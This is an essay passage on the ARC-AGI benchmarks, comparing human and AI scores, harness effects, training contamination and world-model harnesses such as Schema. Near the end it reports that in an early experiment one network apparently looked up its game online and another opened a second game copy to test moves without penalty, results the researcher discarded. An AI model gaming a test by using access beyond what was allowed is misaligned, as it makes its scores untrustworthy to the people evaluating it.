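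Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two people solved each one that the organisers kept. The common statement that people solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that some people solved each puzzle, not that an average person solves them all.

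The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) presents puzzles chosen to resist such searches. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on these puzzles in May 2025. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 90%.

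### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. It made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

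The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public. A game qualified if at least two of its ten testers completed every level on their first encounter with it. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes 30 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 11% for that level. An uncompleted level scores zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the baseline. A system can therefore win many games and still get a low score. For example, if it completed every level with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions, it would score about 8%.

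The table gives some of the record scores under the foundation's standard test conditions on the semi-private games, the 55 games it uses to test commercial networks.

| Network | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from a rescoring in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Opus 4.6 originally scored 0.25%, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players.

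People don't score 100% by this measure either. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI would benefit from a low human score, but the estimate is plausible, since a game could qualify even if eight of its ten testers failed to finish it.

### Memory between moves

Astra's 62.7% comes from what the foundation now calls the Standard harness, which lets the network carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in the official tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness deleted the network's private reasoning after every move, so the network had to work out the game again each time from past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

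OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of losing their beginnings. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on different, harder games, so the two scores are not directly comparable, although some reports ranked the 38.3% higher.

The foundation now also uses a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves reasoning and summarises in this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on the semi-private games in both harnesses. The dollar figures are the cost of the whole run.

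| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

When Astra had access to its earlier reasoning, the effort setting made little difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it did better with no effort than with low effort. This may be because a network without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into its visible replies, which that harness keeps.

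Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

### What could explain the gains

Scores may have risen because networks got better at working out new rules, because companies trained them on this kind of puzzle, or because the networks now do more computation per puzzle.

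There is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data. A network receives ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt doesn't include the colour each number stands for. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless used green for 3 and magenta for 6 in its reasoning, as ARC does. A company could also have a network generate similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer, and train on millions of them. The foundation thinks this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether intentionally or not.

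Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder compares Opus 5's large gain over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 with a much smaller gain on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored lower than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this pattern if Opus 5 had been trained on similar games, though Witness is only one small test and can't show what data Anthropic used.

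Practice on a genre can still produce real learning. In Baxter's terms, a network that trains on thousands of puzzle games may acquire a bias that suits most new puzzle games. People also come to these tests after years of play. High scores on hidden games are good evidence of such a bias, but they give little indication of how fast the network would learn anything other than a puzzle game.

Extra computation explains part of the rise. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. But the maximum-effort run also cost the least, probably because a network that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns. On ARC-AGI-2, the system with the highest verified score at the start of February 2026 reached 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. Five months later, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% at what Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls a negligible cost per task, so higher spending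 per puzzle can't explain that improvement.

### Moves, practice and money

In the Frostbite comparison described earlier, a network played for hundreds of hours and still did far worse than a person with two hours of practice. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. Unlike the Frostbite network, Astra had broad training beforehand, so comparing it with an adult is fairer.

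The count includes actions in the game but not thinking. A system can consider each move for as long as its budget allows, whereas human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. The testers also earned $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer moves, so many may not have tried to keep the number down.

Within a game, people and networks start with the same amount of information. Their earlier practice is much harder to compare, because OpenAI hasn't said how many puzzle games Astra trained on.

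People are much cheaper than Astra. The foundation paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, or $17.78 if they solved it. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 each, about 20 times as much. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Comparing that figure with Astra's cost is unfair to Astra, because OpenAI's price covers hardware and profit as well as electricity.

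### Writing a game's rules as a program

In some systems, the network goes further than keeping notes and writes a program that predicts what the game will do, which is literally a domain model. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built an early system of this kind in 2021, before today's language models. It learned the rules of 90 simple video games as short programs and planned its moves by running those programs. It learned in minutes of play, about as quickly as people did, while conventional deep learning needed far more experience. But the researchers had given it a language for describing games that already included concepts such as objects and collisions.

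The ARC-AGI-2 system that spent $38.99 per puzzle uses programs more loosely, as one of three ways to propose answers. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) had networks propose answers separately by reasoning in words, working from images and writing code. A judge, also a language model, then read all the reasoning together and picked an answer. The system scored 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for the best single network. Unlike a majority vote, the judge could pick a correct answer that only a minority of the attempts had reached. Choosing among separate answers in this way is closer to model selection than to model composition. Land also found that repeated revision lowered the score because it made the candidates too similar.

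Revision works better when a game supplies new evidence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness around the following loop.

1. **Write.** The network writes a program that lists the objects on the screen and the effect of each action. Given the current picture, an action and anything it has stored from earlier moves, the program predicts the next picture.
2. **Check.** The harness replays every recorded move through the program and reports each wrong prediction. The network uses these errors to revise the rules.
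3. **Plan.** A search procedure tries out sequences of actions inside the program, which uses up no moves in the real game. The target can be a win, or a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
4. **Act.** The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first difference it cancels the remaining moves and sends the unexpected result to the network, which returns to the first step.

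Zeng and colleagues illustrate the loop with a game called LS20. The program doesn't yet include a marker that changes colours, so it predicts that a key will stay orange. When the key turns blue, the harness stops the plan, and the network can add the missing rule.

Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games with Claude Fable 5 as the network, compared with 58.7% for the same network in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming harness. Schema completed every game in fewer actions than the human baseline. The researchers removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

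| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The last change harmed performance the most. In one level of LS20, the network treated single-use refuelling stations as reusable. Without the automatic stop, it took 42 more actions after the first sign of a mistake, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

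In other experiments, the program itself mattered less. Rodionov built a similar loop in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). His *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared four versions of a simpler system on the public games. The first only had to keep a written description of the rules. The second also had to keep a working program. The third added regular prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth added software that checked the program's predictions against past moves.

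| Network and effort | Description only | With program | With simplification | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with checking always did best, though it used about two to three times the resources of the description-only version. Using a better network or more reasoning usually raised the score more than switching versions did. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the description-only version completed all 183 public levels in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

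The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rodionov's description-only version could still write and run short scripts at any time, so he tested whether a network needs a permanent program, not whether it needs code. Zeng and colleagues also used only the ten longest games, where a small mistake in a written rule has more time to cause errors.

Since the public games are online, a network may have been trained on their solutions. Access to other software can create a similar problem. In an early version of Rodionov's set-up, one network apparently found the name of its game and downloaded material about it, and another seems to have opened a second copy of a game to try out moves without penalty. He discarded these results and blocked both methods.

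### Other newly made games

ARC-AGI-3 checks only whether a player wins and how many actions that takes. A domain model should also support other tasks, as the example of the toy blocks showed. In 2025 Archana Warrier and colleagues proposed a test protocol called WorldTest, in which the player explores a small world without a goal before learning what the task is. They used it to build AutumnBench, which has 43 grid worlds. The tasks are to fill in hidden parts of a recording, plan a route to a goal, and notice when one of the world's rules has changed. In their tests, 517 people did better than three language models. More computation helped the language models in some worlds but not in others. These results predate the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so they are weak evidence about networks such as Astra.

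DiG-bench, from August 2026, consists of text games in which the player sees short strings of letters, numbers and symbols and must discover both the rules and the goal. At least one person won every game at the first attempt, while the best network in the original tests won 71.4% of them. Zeng and colleagues later tested Astra on the 21 public games. At medium effort, it won 11 games in a basic harness and 19 in Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic harness and all 21 in Schema, so Schema's advantage shrank when the network did more reasoning.

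Longer games test whether a player retains what it learned hours earlier. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to find. In one 36-hour run, Astra in Schema collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 gems and averaged 65,876 actions. Astra learned early that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it added the layout of a new ice maze to its program and found a 38-action route to a gem. Every prediction along the route was correct. Combining the old rule with a new map is a modest example of model composition.

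Scores don't show whether people and networks learn these games in similar ways. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds (2026)* describes a dataset that could help, with 144 successful runs by 64 people who said what they were thinking as they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Researchers can match these comments with each move and compare them with the reasoning of networks in several harnesses.

### Whether the network or the software does the composing

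These systems pose a problem for the one-model view because the best scores come from a network combined with other software. The clearest comparison uses GPT-5.6 Sol, which several teams ran at maximum effort on the same 25 public games.

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, which deletes reasoning | 13.3% |
| The same games with reasoning kept and long conversations summarised | 38.3% |
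| Codex, OpenAI's programming harness | 62.3% |
| Rodionov's harness, description only | 96.0% |
| Schema | 96.7% |
| Rodionov's harness, with program and checking | 98.8% |

The teams used somewhat different settings and limits, so small differences in score are not meaningful. But scores varied by 85 points with the same weights.

An advocate of the one-model view can argue that the network did the composing. None of these harnesses contained the rules of any game, so the network had to work them out. Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games is stronger evidence, because the Provider Adapter adds memory but no simulator or search procedure. Astra kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A person who forgot all her reasoning after every move would also play badly, so it seems fair to give the network memory.

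Networks can also write much of the extra software themselves. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a light harness built around a log of past moves that the network can search with code. In one game, Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed the log through its own simulator and checked the predictions, a step that Schema supplies ready-made. ARC Prize tried Astra in this harness on a maze game with guards. Astra first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. This is model composition, and nobody had told Astra which parts to combine. However, mazes with guards are common in video games, so the parts were probably familiar.

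The opposing argument is that the software supplies what the network lacks. A network with frozen weights stores nothing in them about the game in progress, and it is unreliable at long searches and exact checks. Schema's automatic stop added 20 points, which suggests that Opus 4.8 often carried on after the evidence contradicted its rules. The designers also supplied advice. Rodionov's description-only version included prompts to write down the rules, analyse failures and look for missed clues. This version scored 34 points more than the same network in plain Codex, although other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Roitblat would count such advice as anthropogenic debt.

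Early harnesses support this second argument. Researchers at Duke University developed one using three public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but left it at 0.0% on the game BP35. The foundation concluded that such gains reflected the designers' ingenuity more than the network's ability. But in July GPT-5.6 Sol completed BP35 in both of Rodionov's versions, with prompts that were the same for every game. As networks have improved, the software has needed to be less specific to each game.

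In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use as fair, but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. By this standard, Astra's adapter score can be credited to the network, while Schema's scores on ARC-AGI-3 can be credited to it only in part, at best. That seems reasonable, although Schema also worked on two other benchmarks, so it isn't just a trick for one test.

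The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses therefore mostly measures memory, and doesn't show that Astra couldn't build a domain model. It does reveal a weakness in Astra's note-taking, because the Standard harness let it write any notes it liked, and good enough notes would have preserved most of what it needed. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their own thoughts.

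These results also weaken the objection that a network's hypothesis space is fixed before it is given a problem. A network that writes programs can try any rule that a program can express, and it can replace one description of a game with another without changing its weights. This is easier in the games than in most real problems, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result and there is always a definite way to win. ARC Prize gives similar reasons for not treating Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence.
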